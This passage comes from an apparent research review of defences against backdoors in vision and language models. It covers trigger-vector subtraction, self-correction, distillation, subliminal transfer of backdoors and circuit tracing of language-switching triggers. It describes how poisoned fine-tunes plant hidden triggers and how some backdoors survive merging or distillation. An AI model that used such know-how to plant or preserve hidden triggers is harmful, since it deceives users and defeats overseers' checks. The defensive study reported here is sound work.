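Abdelraheem and colleagues apply this definition to a single poisoned fine-tune, treating clean images as the inputs for one task and triggered images as the inputs for the other. They hypothesize that large pre-trained vision models are disentangled in this sense for common backdoor attacks.

The linear classifier with weights 2, −1 and 5 shows what subtraction would do in an ideal case. Suppose its weights were 1, 0 and 0 before the fine-tune. Suppose also that the third coordinate is 1 when the trigger is present and zero in all real data. The fine-tune then added a skill vector (1, −1, 0) and a trigger vector (0, 0, 5). On the triggered input (1, 3, 1), the backdoored classifier's score is 2 − 3 + 5 = 4. Subtracting the trigger vector lowers the score to −1, the same as without the trigger, and leaves the skill vector in place.

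However, this ideal repair violates the formal definition of disentanglement, which requires the skill vector to have no effect on triggered inputs. After the trigger vector is removed, a strictly disentangled classifier would therefore score (1, 3, 1) as it did before the fine-tune, which gives +1 and the opposite answer. In the capital-city case, the model would stop repeating wrong guesses after "Quartz ledger:", but it would also lose its new resistance to wrong guesses on those prompts. Defenders instead want the trigger vector to have no effect on clean inputs and the skill vector to keep working when the trigger is present.

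### Estimating the trigger vector

The method starts from the backdoored weights, θ_b, and a small set of images that all contain the trigger and all have the attacker's chosen label. For CIFAR-100 that label was "orange", so a picture of a fox in the set has the trigger added and the label "orange". The defender trains the backdoored model further on these images, measures how the weights change, and subtracts a scaled copy of the change:

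τ̂ = θ_after − θ_b  and  θ_repaired = θ_b − ατ̂.

The model can learn only the response to the trigger from the extra images, so training on them should move the weights mainly towards a stronger backdoor, and reversing that change should weaken it. Mixing clean images into the set worsened the trade-off between attack success and clean accuracy, presumably because the vector then included some of the skill. The defender picks α by trying a range of values on a validation set. In a test with the warping trigger, changing α by 10% either way made almost no difference.

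For one small step of ordinary training, subtraction is the same as gradient ascent. The step changes the weights by −ηg, where g is the gradient of the error on the triggered examples and η is the step size. Subtracting α times that change adds αηg, which is a gradient-ascent step. Over many steps the methods diverge, because gradient ascent recalculates its direction as the error grows, while subtraction follows a direction fixed in advance. In the experiments, one or two passes of gradient ascent could match subtraction, but further passes often sharply reduced clean accuracy.

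### Results on three datasets

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each possible class, so it can recognise many classes before any fine-tuning. Abdelraheem and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder and kept its text encoder fixed. The training sets ranged from about 16,000 images for SUN397, a collection of scenes, to 45,000 for ImageNet. The attacker poisoned 3% of each set, which came to between about 480 and 1,350 triggered images. The defender used 2,000 triggered images, more than the attacker had planted in any of the sets.

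Before the repair, attack success was between 91% and 100%. Subtraction lowered it to under 2% in all nine combinations of dataset and trigger, and to under 0.2% in seven. The table shows the share of skill gain kept for all three triggers, calculated as before from the published accuracies. It also covers a transfer test, in which the researchers took trigger vectors from backdoored ImageNet models and subtracted them from models fine-tuned on the other two datasets.

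| Dataset | Trigger | Accuracy kept, own vector | Skill gain kept, own vector | Accuracy kept, ImageNet vector | Skill gain kept, ImageNet vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Patch | 96% | 88% | 95% | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 | Overlay | 96% | 87% | 95% | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 | Warping | 99% | 96% | 98% | 95% |
| SUN397 | Patch | 95% | 71% | 93% | 59% |
| SUN397 | Overlay | 98% | 90% | 84% | 11% |
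| SUN397 | Warping | 98% | 89% | 99% | 92% |
| ImageNet-1K | Patch | 95% | 56% | – | – |
| ImageNet-1K | Overlay | 98% | 82% | – | – |
| ImageNet-1K | Warping | 97% | 77% | – | – |

When the vector is estimated on the model itself, about 82% of the gain remains on average. This is a good result, but it is further from complete separation than the 97% average for accuracy suggests.

The transfer test is evidence that the vectors capture something general about a trigger. The CIFAR-100 models had the same trigger and target label as the ImageNet model, while the SUN397 models shared only the trigger. Attack success fell to 5% or less in every case. But with the overlay trigger on SUN397, accuracy also dropped from 74.8% to 62.9%. The listed starting point was 61.5%, so the transferred vector removed nearly everything the model had learned in fine-tuning along with the backdoor.

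These shares depend on the starting accuracies, which the paper lists in a column labelled "init_CA" without defining it. Each dataset has the same value for all three triggers, which is consistent with accuracy before fine-tuning. But elsewhere the paper gives higher accuracies for the original CLIP model, such as 63.3% on ImageNet instead of 59.6%. With the higher figures, the share kept would fall from 56% to 13% for the ImageNet patch, and from 11% to slightly below zero for the borrowed overlay vector on SUN397. The share for the CIFAR-100 patch would only fall from 88% to 86%, because fine-tuning improved accuracy so much on that dataset. The evidence that the skill survives is therefore strong for CIFAR-100 and much weaker for ImageNet.

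Two of the three conditions for separation have also not been fully tested. The study reports how often triggered images receive the attacker's label, but not how often they receive the correct one, so it cannot rule out trigger shifting. *Don't Shift the Trigger* documents that problem after gradient ascent, and subtraction is similar enough to need the same check. Average accuracy could also hide damage to the target class. Every image used to estimate the vector has the label "orange", so subtracting the vector might make the model less likely to recognise real oranges. Even if the model lost that class completely, average accuracy on CIFAR-100 would fall by at most one percentage point.

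Other kinds of vision model gave weaker results. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, removing the patch-triggered backdoor lowered clean accuracy by five to ten points, and attack success on SUN397 remained at 5%. A transformer trained on images without captions lost about five points on CIFAR-100 with the overlay and warping triggers. The paper does not give starting accuracies for these models, so readers cannot calculate how much of the gain they kept.

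### What the low error shows

To test their hypothesis directly, the researchers needed a skill vector as well as a trigger vector. They subtracted the scaled trigger vector from the total change between the original CLIP weights and the backdoored ones, and treated the remainder as the skill vector. They then calculated the disentanglement error for many combinations of the two vectors' strengths. The error was low over a large region for all three triggers.

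At full strength, the original model plus the skill vector is exactly the repaired model, so the first part of the error measures how often the repaired and backdoored models disagree on clean images. This is close to the condition that ordinary outputs stay the same. The second part compares the backdoored model with the original CLIP plus only the trigger vector, on triggered images. A low value in the second part means that the trigger vector is enough to create the backdoor in a model that never learned the skill. This is better evidence for separation than accuracy alone, because it suggests that the backdoor does not rely on the weight changes behind the skill.

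A low error does not show that the change can be divided in only one way. The skill vector is defined as whatever remains after the trigger vector is subtracted, so the two always add up to the whole, and a slightly different trigger vector would give a slightly different skill vector that might fit equally well. The defender also chose the division by supplying 2,000 images with the trigger. These images serve much the same purpose as the pair of inputs, with and without the trigger, that resolved the ambiguity in the rotated factors example. The CLIP results are therefore consistent with the argument that separation needs outside information, and they show that a simple edit can achieve much of the separation when that information is available.

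The hypothesis is also limited to common attacks, which may matter because an attacker who controls the fine-tune can influence disentanglement. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) gives two possible sources of disentanglement, the pre-trained model and the way the task vectors were constructed, and the attacker can influence the second. Abdelraheem and colleagues did test one attack designed to survive model merging, in which a developer combines several fine-tuned models by adding their task vectors. When the trigger was known, subtraction reduced the attack's success to 0.14% and lowered clean accuracy only from 74.0% to 73.5%.

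### The image-caption experiments

In a larger experiment that features prominently in the paper, the researchers trained whole CLIP models on 500,000 captioned images, 1,500 of them poisoned, and measured accuracy on ImageNet. The results do not test whether a newly learned skill survives subtraction, because training with the patch backdoor slightly reduced accuracy, from 63.3% to 61.7%. Subtraction reduced it further, to 59.3%. Applying the formula for skill gain to these figures would give a meaningless 246%.

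The experiment does test whether a repair preserves abilities from pre-training. It compared subtraction with ordinary CLIP training and two specialised defences, CleanCLIP and RoCLIP, all three of which fine-tune on 100,000 clean images and captions. Against the patch, these defences left attack success at between 4% and 48% and reduced accuracy to 50% or 51%. Subtraction, using 1,500 triggered examples, left attack success at 0.4%. The difference in accuracy was larger on CIFAR-100, which was not part of the training. The backdoored model scored 63.8% there both before and after subtraction, but between 41% and 52% after fine-tuning on clean data.

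The comparison gave subtraction two advantages. Subtraction used examples of the actual attack, whereas the other defences assume that the defender has none. CleanCLIP and ordinary fine-tuning also ran at ten times the learning rate used for the poisoned training and for subtraction, which may account for some of the forgetting, although CleanCLIP's designers recommend that setting.

Gradient ascent is a fairer baseline because it used the same triggered examples as subtraction. On the smaller CLIP model, the patch attack still succeeded 8% of the time after gradient ascent and 0.4% after subtraction, at nearly the same accuracy. On the larger model, the two methods were about equal. Against BadCLIP, a patch optimised to attack CLIP models, both methods reduced attack success to below 0.2%, with accuracy of 73.2% for gradient ascent and 72.7% for subtraction. Fine-tuning on clean data left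 BadCLIP's success rate between 74% and 99%. Knowing the trigger made far more difference than the choice between subtraction and gradient ascent, although subtraction was less sensitive to when the defender stopped.

### When the trigger is unknown

Abdelraheem and colleagues also tested a defender who has only clean images. They used DECREE, an existing method that searches for the smallest pattern that makes a model encode all images almost identically. The defender adds this pattern to clean images, notes which class the model predicts most often, and builds a substitute set of triggered examples. The rest of the method is the same, except that the defender keeps increasing α for about ten steps after the substitute trigger stops working, because the real trigger's success kept falling during those steps. The defender stops early if clean accuracy would drop below about 90% of its earlier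 level.

On the smaller CLIP model, subtraction using reconstructed triggers reduced attack success to below 1% for the patch, overlay and warping attacks. Gradient ascent with the same triggers reduced it to only 8%, 76% and 36% respectively. Accuracy after subtraction was 60.3% for the patch but only 55.6% for the overlay, close to the permitted minimum. On the larger model, where the limit on lost accuracy was stricter, the patch attack still succeeded 15% of the time.

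The method had no result for BadCLIP because DECREE does not detect that backdoor. Subtraction did remove BadCLIP when the researchers supplied the real trigger, so the failure was in the search. A backdoor may therefore be separable in the weights even if a particular defender cannot find its vector.

For a fifth trigger, a pattern of faint waves across the image, the search found the wrong target. The reconstructed pattern made the backdoored model answer "television", although the attacker's label was "banana". The original, clean CLIP model also answered "television" to that pattern, so the search had found a natural bias like the one towards tennis balls. The researchers identified the real target by finding the class whose score had risen most from the clean model to the backdoored one. Attack success then fell from 99% to 5%, but accuracy also fell, from 61.4% to 55.4%. This method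 requires a clean reference model, which a defender who has downloaded a fine-tuned model may not have.

### Subtracting somebody else's backdoor

If all backdoors changed the weights in much the same way, a defender could prepare one vector in advance and subtract it from any suspicious model. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński et al., 2025) proposes such a defence for merged CLIP models. It defines a backdoor vector as the weights of a backdoored fine-tune minus those of a clean fine-tune on the same task. This definition is more direct than Abdelraheem and colleagues', but it requires a clean model, which a defender usually lacks. The defender instead makes a vector for a trigger of their own, such as a white square, and subtracts that.

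This defence did poorly in independent tests by Zhu and colleagues, who merged six fine-tuned CLIP models, one of them backdoored. When the attack used full fine-tuning, subtracting the generic vector lowered attack success from 98% to 64% and average clean accuracy from 63.6% to 42.9%. When the attack fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, attack success fell to 9%, but accuracy again dropped by about 20 points. Zhu and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of separating the weights behind the backdoor from those behind the clean tasks.

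There may also be a geometric reason. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) shows that, in a linear approximation, complete removal needs an update directly opposite to the backdoor's direction. On CIFAR-100, Pawlak and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.50, or an angle of 60 degrees, between the vectors for a simple patch and for a merging-resistant attack. To cancel a backdoor vector of length 1 with a vector at that angle, a defender must subtract two units of it. This also moves the weights 1.73 units in a perpendicular direction, which does nothing against the backdoor and may damage other abilities. If the angle were only 10 degrees, the perpendicular movement would be 0.18 units.

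The poor results are therefore stronger evidence against generic vectors than against separation. Zhu and colleagues' own defence trains a vector against features extracted from the backdoored model. It reduced the success rate of the attack based on full fine-tuning to 0.5%, but lowered clean accuracy by about five points. Such a repair needs a vector fitted to the particular backdoor.

### From images to language

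The experiments support only the claim that, in CLIP and a few similar vision models, a defender who has examples of a visual trigger can usually find a weight change that removes most of the backdoor's effect and leaves most of the skill. Whether this extends to language models depends on how closely the backdoor and the skill are related. Detecting a patch has little to do with telling a fox from a truck, but in the capital-city case both behaviours begin by identifying the user's guess.

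Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, studied how the relationship between two tasks affects whether one can be removed without losing the other. They used a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It has one layer, and each task depends on a single pattern in the input. They proved that subtracting one task's vector removes that task and preserves the other if the two patterns are unrelated or opposed. If the patterns are closely aligned, no amount of subtraction is guaranteed to do both.

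They illustrated this with a larger vision model that sorted coloured digits into odd and even. When the two tasks were unrelated, subtraction lowered accuracy on the unwanted task to 50%, which is chance, and on the other by only 0.6 points. When the tasks were aligned, not subtracting at all worked best. The capital-city case fits neither category neatly, because the behaviours share the step of identifying the guess and then do opposite things with it.

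Existing language-model experiments don't settle the question. Subtraction can reduce general traits such as toxicity in GPT-2, and *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) extends the approach to traits such as "evil" without fine-tuning. A trait is easier to target than a trigger-bound behaviour because the defender wants less of it on every input. Khilar's subtraction experiment with SmolLM2 is closer to the trigger-bound case, but it used a vector for agreement in general, and subtracting it lowered clean accuracy by twenty points. The CLIP method would instead train the model further on prompts that begin with "Quartz ledger:" and repeat wrong guesses, which might produce a narrower vector.

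There is also evidence that backdoors in language models are not separate from one another. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors in each of six language models. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time by showing it text in which nothing unusual followed the trigger. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, training against the trigger for German output also suppressed the backdoor for French output, as did training against the triggers for upper or lower case. The same amount of training on ordinary text had no such effect. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds.

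This helps defenders, but it conflicts with strict disentanglement, under which a change learned from inputs with one trigger would not affect behaviour on inputs with another. It is weaker evidence about skills, because the models' scores on general benchmarks held up. The backdoors may therefore overlap more with each other than with the models' other capabilities. Bouger and colleagues retrained the models rather than subtracting anything, so they did not test the CLIP method.

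Nobody appears to have tested whether subtracting a trigger vector removes a backdoor and keeps the skill in a language model that learned both together. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, trained models that would suit this test by fine-tuning three language models on school mathematics problems with 5% of the examples poisoned. Their own defence adjusts the models' activations, not their weights, and left average attack success at between 39% and 50%. Kim and colleagues did edit weights to remove backdoors from language models, but they derived the edit from activations and had little new skill to preserve. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, found that several weight edits to language models suppressed backdoors without erasing them, so low attack success after an edit may be temporary. A direct test would subtract a trigger vector from a model like those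 of Huo and colleagues, compare its mathematics scores with those from before the fine-tune, and check whether it solves the problems correctly when the trigger is present.

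## The case that clean outputs do not require separation

Subtracting a trigger vector works only if the defender can find the vector, and the search failed against BadCLIP. The third position is that a defender can skip the search, leave the skill and the backdoor entangled, and still get clean answers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) also treats removing a behaviour without identifying it as a different problem from detecting or reconstructing it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare the idea to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They proved that it can work even against undetectable backdoors if the correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns.

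### Answering from random queries

The technique relies on random self-reducibility. A task has this property if one can work out the answer for any input from the answers for randomly chosen inputs. Computer scientists have used it since the 1980s to correct programs that are wrong on a small share of inputs.

Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 100, and the correct answer f(x) is the remainder after dividing 7x by 101. The correct answer for 10 is 70, but an attacker has made the model answer 0. All its other answers are right, so it is wrong on about 1% of inputs. Because f is linear,

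f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for every r, where sums and differences wrap around at 101 as hours do at 12. To answer for 10, the defender draws r at random from 0 to 100, queries the model at 10 + r and at r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If r is 50, the model answers 16 for 60 and 47 for 50. The difference is −31, which wraps around to 70.

A round can go wrong only if one of its two queries hits the input with the wrong answer. Each query does so about 1% of the time, so a round errs at most 2% of the time. The defender then runs three rounds with fresh values of r and takes the majority answer. At least two rounds must err for the majority to be wrong, and the probability of that is at most

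3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12%. Five rounds bring it below 0.01%.

Choosing the input gives an attacker no advantage here. If a model is queried directly and is wrong on only 1% of inputs, an attacker can get a wrong answer every time by submitting one of those. With the random shift, each query is uniformly random whichever input the attacker picks, as long as the attacker cannot predict r. As r runs through its 101 possible values, 10 + r (modulo 101) takes each value from 0 to 100 exactly once, and the same is true for any other x. Averaging answers over slightly altered inputs lacks this protection, because an attacker can corrupt the answers on all the inputs near a chosen one.

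The procedure treats the model as a black box, and the defender can check its overall error rate on a small labelled sample. However, the defender has to assume that the correct answers follow the rule. The skill survives because the defender uses the model's correct answers on other inputs to work out the answer for 10. The backdoor also stays in the weights, so the defender has to run the procedure for every input.

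### How far the guarantees reach

Real-valued inputs from a limited range do not wrap around, so x + r may fall outside the range on which the model is reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two points on a straight line through x, each uniformly random on its own, and extrapolate from the model's outputs at those points to estimate the answer at x. The number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables, and the defender needs no labelled examples. However, the two points are usually far from x, which magnifies small errors. If a model with 100 input variables is accurate to within one dollar on nearly all inputs, the basic method guarantees accuracy only to within 2,000 dollars, and an attacker can shift the answer by up to that amount. An improved version uses labelled examples to remove systematic bias, but its error margin still grows almost in proportion to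 the number of variables.

If the correct answers follow a polynomial of degree d, the defender needs d + 1 points on the line. Errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d, where n is the number of variables. For 100 variables and degree 2, this factor is 160,000, ignoring constant factors.

The third guarantee covers yes-or-no inputs, coded as +1 and −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of selected inputs. A function is Fourier-heavy if all its non-zero weights are at least some threshold τ in size. The defender queries the suspicious model to list the parities with large weights, then estimates their weights from fresh labelled data. An attacker who alters few answers cannot move any weight far enough to change the list. Because the defender keeps only this list from the suspicious model, the new model is practically independent of which accurate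 model the attacker supplied.

This guarantee covers shallow decision trees, for which the method can take far fewer resources than learning from scratch. It requires an extremely accurate model. For trees up to seven questions deep on 128 input variables, τ is 1/64, and the proof allows the model to be wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs, or fewer than two in a million.

None of these results extends to ordinary language tasks. Self-correction needs a known rule that connects the answer for one input to the answers for random others, and no such rule yields the capital of Peru from the capitals of randomly chosen countries. The proofs also assume uniformly distributed inputs, but a random string of words is almost never a sensible prompt. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the correct answers have no structure at all, a defender can replace queries to the suspicious model with a similar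 number of random labelled examples, and so might as well train a new model. They leave open whether the same approach works for broader families of functions that are closer to real-world data.

A rule also overrides genuine exceptions. If the correct answer for 10 were 0, the procedure would still return 70. The defender must therefore know that departures from the rule are mistakes, though not where those mistakes are. This is the kind of outside information that the first position requires.

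### Retraining with a clean teacher

When no rule is available, a second model can supply the clean answers through distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger, but in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) use a small clean model to retrain a large backdoored one. They call their method W2SDefense.

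The defender first fine-tunes a small language model such as BERT, the teacher, on clean examples of the task. They then train the backdoored model on the same examples, changing only a small set of added weights. This training reduces a weighted sum of three errors: the error on the correct labels, the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities, and the squared distance between their final internal features, after an extra layer resizes the teacher's features to match. The defender does not need the trigger, but does need a teacher known to be clean, a clean training set for the task and access to the backdoored model's weights.

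Zhao and colleagues tested W2SDefense on three large models that judged whether film reviews were positive. When the trigger was two rare letters, training on the labels alone left attack success between 93% and 99.8%. W2SDefense reduced it to between 2% and 7% and changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. On a mathematical reasoning task, attack success fell from 90.1% to 3.1% and accuracy from 47.2% to 46.2%. The defence was less effective when the models sorted news by topic and the trigger was a sentence structure, where attack success remained between 16% and 47%.

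Most of the effect seems to come from matching the teacher's features. In a test on LLaMA3 with a fixed sentence as the trigger, training on labels alone left attack success at 99.9%. Adding the teacher's probabilities reduced it only to 84%, and adding its features instead reduced it to 5%.

These results are weak evidence about whether a skill learned in a shared fine-tune survives. In the main experiments, the attacker had poisoned the models with a different dataset of film reviews, and the defender then taught them the task from clean data. Zhao and colleagues do not report accuracy before that clean training, so readers cannot calculate how well the models could already do the task, and high accuracy afterwards may reflect relearning.

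Under these assumptions, many defenders also have an easier option. In the capital-city case, someone with enough clean questions about capitals could fine-tune an untouched copy of SmolLM2 and discard the backdoored one. W2SDefense is more useful if no clean copy of the large model exists. It also requires a small teacher that is good enough at the task, which is plausible for film reviews but less plausible for a skill that only large models can learn.

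### When the teacher has the backdoor

A defender without clean examples may have no source for the skill except the backdoored model. They could still collect its answers to prompts without the trigger and train a fresh model on them. The planted behaviour would not appear in this data, so one might expect the fresh model to learn only the skill.

Research on subliminal learning casts doubt on this. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) defines subliminal learning as the transfer of a behaviour or bias from a teacher model to a student model that was initially identical to it. Humans cannot see the patterns responsible, so a defender cannot rule out a transfer by reading the data.

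Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, showed that backdoors can pass to a student in this way. They trained teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, then trained students on number sequences written by the teachers. Although the sequences contained no names and no French, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. The teachers' rate was 95.5%, and the three students' rates ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%.

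The transfer occurred under favourable conditions:

- Teacher and student started from the same base model.
- The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token (a word or part of one), which contain more information than the tokens it actually wrote.
- Both fine-tunes changed only the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between positions in a text. Dubiński and colleagues say that this is not standard practice.
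- The researchers kept the half of the sequences that were most characteristic of the teacher.

A student trained only on a teacher's text, without its probabilities, also acquired the backdoor, but it needed 50 times as much data. The share of prompts with female names that it answered in French peaked at 17.0% and was 8.5% at the end of training.

Transfer from teacher to student may require a shared base model. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with letter counting, a skill that also passed to students through unrelated text. A student with the same base as its teacher improved from 27.3% to 59.8%, almost half of the teacher's gain. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, no better than before, though it could learn the skill when trained on it directly. The researchers did not repeat the backdoor experiment across families, but the result suggests that defenders should choose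 a student from a different family than the teacher's.

How the student learns may matter just as much. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained some teachers on science questions and others to refuse any request that contained a trigger. Students then learned from a teacher's responses to 3,000 general questions, using either the text alone or the teacher's output probabilities for that text. The table gives results for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and the trigger that transferred most readily to it. The share of the gain passed on is calculated like the share of skill gain kept, with the teacher in place of the backdoored model.

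| Model | Science accuracy (%) | Teacher's gain passed on | Refusals with trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 73.7 | – | 0.0 |
| Student trained on text | 78.0 | 62% | 3.0 |
| Student trained on probabilities | 78.2 | 64% | 69.0 |
| Teachers | 80.6 | 100% | 99.0 |

Adding the probabilities barely improved the skill but transferred most of the backdoor. The backdoor pattern held in the other students too. With text alone, refusals of triggered requests averaged 1.3% over all students and triggers, slightly below the 2.2% before distillation. With probabilities, they averaged 31.0% and reached 85.5% in one Gemma model.

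The comparison for skills is weaker. The largest Gemma teacher did not improve from its science training, so its students had no improvement to learn. Most of the experiments ran only once. The skill and the backdoor also came from separate teachers, and a single teacher that had learned both in the same fine-tune might pass them on differently.

Subliminal learning therefore does not rule out distillation from a backdoored teacher, but it means that trigger-free data does not guarantee a clean student. The evidence favours training on text alone, with a student from a different model family than the teacher. W2SDefense avoids the problem if its teacher is clean.

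### Resetting suspicious inputs

A defender can also leave the weights alone and intervene while the model runs. *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) presents a way to do this for image classifiers. The method works on the model's features, the list of numbers h from which the last layer computes the answer.

The defender begins by running 2,000 clean images through the model and recording their features. For every new image, they then measure how unusual its features are with the squared Mahalanobis distance,

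s(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where μ is the average of the clean features and Σ is their covariance matrix. A deviation counts for more if clean features rarely vary in that direction. With a single feature, a deviation of 5 scores 25 if the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 if it is 10. The defender sets a threshold that about 10% of clean images exceed. If a new image exceeds it, they replace its features with the average for clean images outside the attacker's target class.

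Yu tested this on CIFAR-10 with four triggers. On average, attack success fell from 99.5% to 7.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 89.2%. The classifiers kept about 93% of the above-chance accuracy they had gained in training. Accuracy on the target class fell more, from 96.9% to 84.7%. All of these accuracy losses come from the 9.5% of clean images that the method flags, because the others pass through unchanged.

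For comparison, Yu tried to remove the trigger's direction from the features, using matched images with and without the trigger. Even with these pairs, attack success stayed between 68% and 94% for three of the four triggers. So in these classifiers, a defender could suppress the attacker's answer without being able to separate the trigger's effect.

The method suppresses that answer but usually doesn't give the right one, because all flagged images end up with the same features and so receive the same answer. If triggered images are spread evenly over the nine other classes, the shared answer is right about one time in nine. The method therefore fails the condition that a repaired model should treat a triggered input as if the trigger were absent. Declining to answer flagged images would be about as useful, and more honest towards users.

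The method also needs more than clean images. The defender must know the target class to leave it out of the average, and Yu used triggered images once, to choose the settings. With those settings fixed, the warping trigger still succeeded 28% of the time. On two of eight network designs, the method flagged only 27% and 10% of triggered images.

Yu's final test used an attacker who had trained the model with this defence in mind. The method flagged 97% of the triggered images, but the attack still succeeded 99.6% of the time, because the model gave the attacker's answer even after the reset. Refusing to answer on flagged images would have stopped most of these attacks, but would also have rejected one clean image in ten.

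## Whether a backdoor has internal machinery of its own

A defender can remove a backdoor without harming the model's other abilities only if the backdoor runs on parts that do nothing else, because removing parts that the model also needs for ordinary tasks should make it worse at those tasks. To look for parts used only by a backdoor, some researchers trace how a trigger takes effect inside a language model, and others remove one backdoor and check what happens to the rest.

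### Attention heads and activation patching

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. For each position in the text, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the information at each position separately. A model with eight billion parameters often has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads.

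Activation patching measures how much a single component contributes to a behaviour. The researcher runs the model on a prompt that produces the behaviour and on a similar prompt that does not. They then repeat the second run, but replace one component's output with its output from the first. If y is the first token of the behaviour, the component's effect is

Δ = log p(y | second prompt, component patched) − log p(y | second prompt).

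Suppose a French word has a probability of 1% on the second prompt, and patching one head raises this to 2%. The head's effect is then log 2, or about 0.69.

Patching shows whether a component can help cause the behaviour. In ablation, the reverse test, the researcher disables the component and checks whether the behaviour disappears. The two tests can give different results, especially if other components can have the same effect.

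### Triggers that switch the language

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to Gaperon, a family of English and French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers planted two harmless backdoors during pre-training so that researchers could study them. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

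The researchers took 1,000 English passages, split each into an opening and a continuation, and had another language model translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. To find the heads that respond to a trigger, they compared openings followed by the real trigger with openings followed by a fake Latin phrase of the same length. They patched each head's average output from the real-trigger runs into the fake-trigger runs and measured the change in the probability of the first French or German token. To find the heads that normally set the output language, they left out the triggers and compared openings in the target language with openings in English.

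They then listed the ten strongest heads from each test and compared the lists with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Over the three model sizes and two languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so between three and six of the ten trigger heads were also language heads. In the 8B model, five were shared for French and six for German. Two random lists of ten from 1,024 heads would share about a tenth of a head on average, and the chance of sharing five is below one in a million.

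Largely the same heads set the output language for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so planting the backdoors did not create these language heads. In each model, the most strongly shared head's average output after the French trigger resembled its output in natural French (cosine similarity of 0.37 or more in the two larger models) and had little in common with its output in German.

When Lasnier and colleagues ablated (disabled) the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and after a natural German opening. For French, ablation made almost no difference in either case in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models have spare routes for producing French because so much of the training data was French. Ablation never harmed the backdoor without also harming the models' ordinary skill in the language.

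This is good evidence that the two triggers act partly through ordinary language machinery. Some overlap was to be expected, though, because the planted behaviour is writing French or German, which a model can hardly do without the parts that produce those languages. Both patching tests also scored heads by their effect on the first foreign token, which favours heads involved in the last steps of producing it. In each comparison, between four and seven of the ten trigger heads were not among the top ten language heads. Lasnier and colleagues did not test whether cutting only the trigger heads outside that top ten would stop the trigger, and they leave open whether harmful backdoors work in the same way.

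### How the trigger reaches the language machinery

The overlap is in attention heads, most of them in the upper layers, whereas the model recognises the trigger in the first quarter of its layers or earlier. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through all of Gaperon-8B and found three stages.

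1. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads together gather information about the trigger's nine tokens into the position of the last one. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.
2. The signal then passes through the middle layers at that position. A classifier trained to tell French from English labels the activations there as English for much of the way, although destroying them stops the switch.
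3. The MLP in the last layer turns the signal into a preference for French words. It accounts for about 62% of the trigger's effect, and it treats the trigger's signal and the signal from natural French alike.

On this account, the model processes the trigger separately from ordinary French through most of its layers, and the two share a pathway near the output. The evidence for this separation is mostly indirect. In many of the middle layers, the difference between French and English text does not form a stable direction, so the classifier's failure to detect the trigger does not prove that the trigger and French signals are independent.

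If a backdoor had its own route through the model, a defender could disable it by blocking that route. The trigger's effect passes through one position, and Kulumba and colleagues eliminated about 95% of it by replacing the activations there with those of common English words. But the same position also carries information about the rest of the text, and the model sometimes produced nonsense after the replacement. The researchers did not measure the damage to the model's ordinary French, and they say it is an open question whether the two signals can be separated.

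A more targeted intervention may work better. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. They looked for features active on the last token of a trigger but inactive on ordinary translation requests and samples of pre-training text. They then removed these features from the model's activations on triggered prompts.

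This worked well in the residual stream about halfway through the 8B model. The share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French fell from 82% to 3%, and the share for German from 92% to zero. The best detecting feature in each case was active almost only on triggers, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.999 out of 1. Adding a single feature to prompts without a trigger made the model continue 89% of them in French. This is the strongest evidence so far that a language model can represent a trigger separately from the behaviour it sets off, since a feature that is inactive on ordinary text should be safe to remove.

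Some features in the attention layers detected the French trigger perfectly, yet removing them changed nothing, so a feature can respond only to the trigger without controlling the behaviour. At the end of the network, the features most associated with the French trigger were mostly signs of ordinary French output. Removing them did not reduce the share of French continuations, which was 71% before and 77% after.

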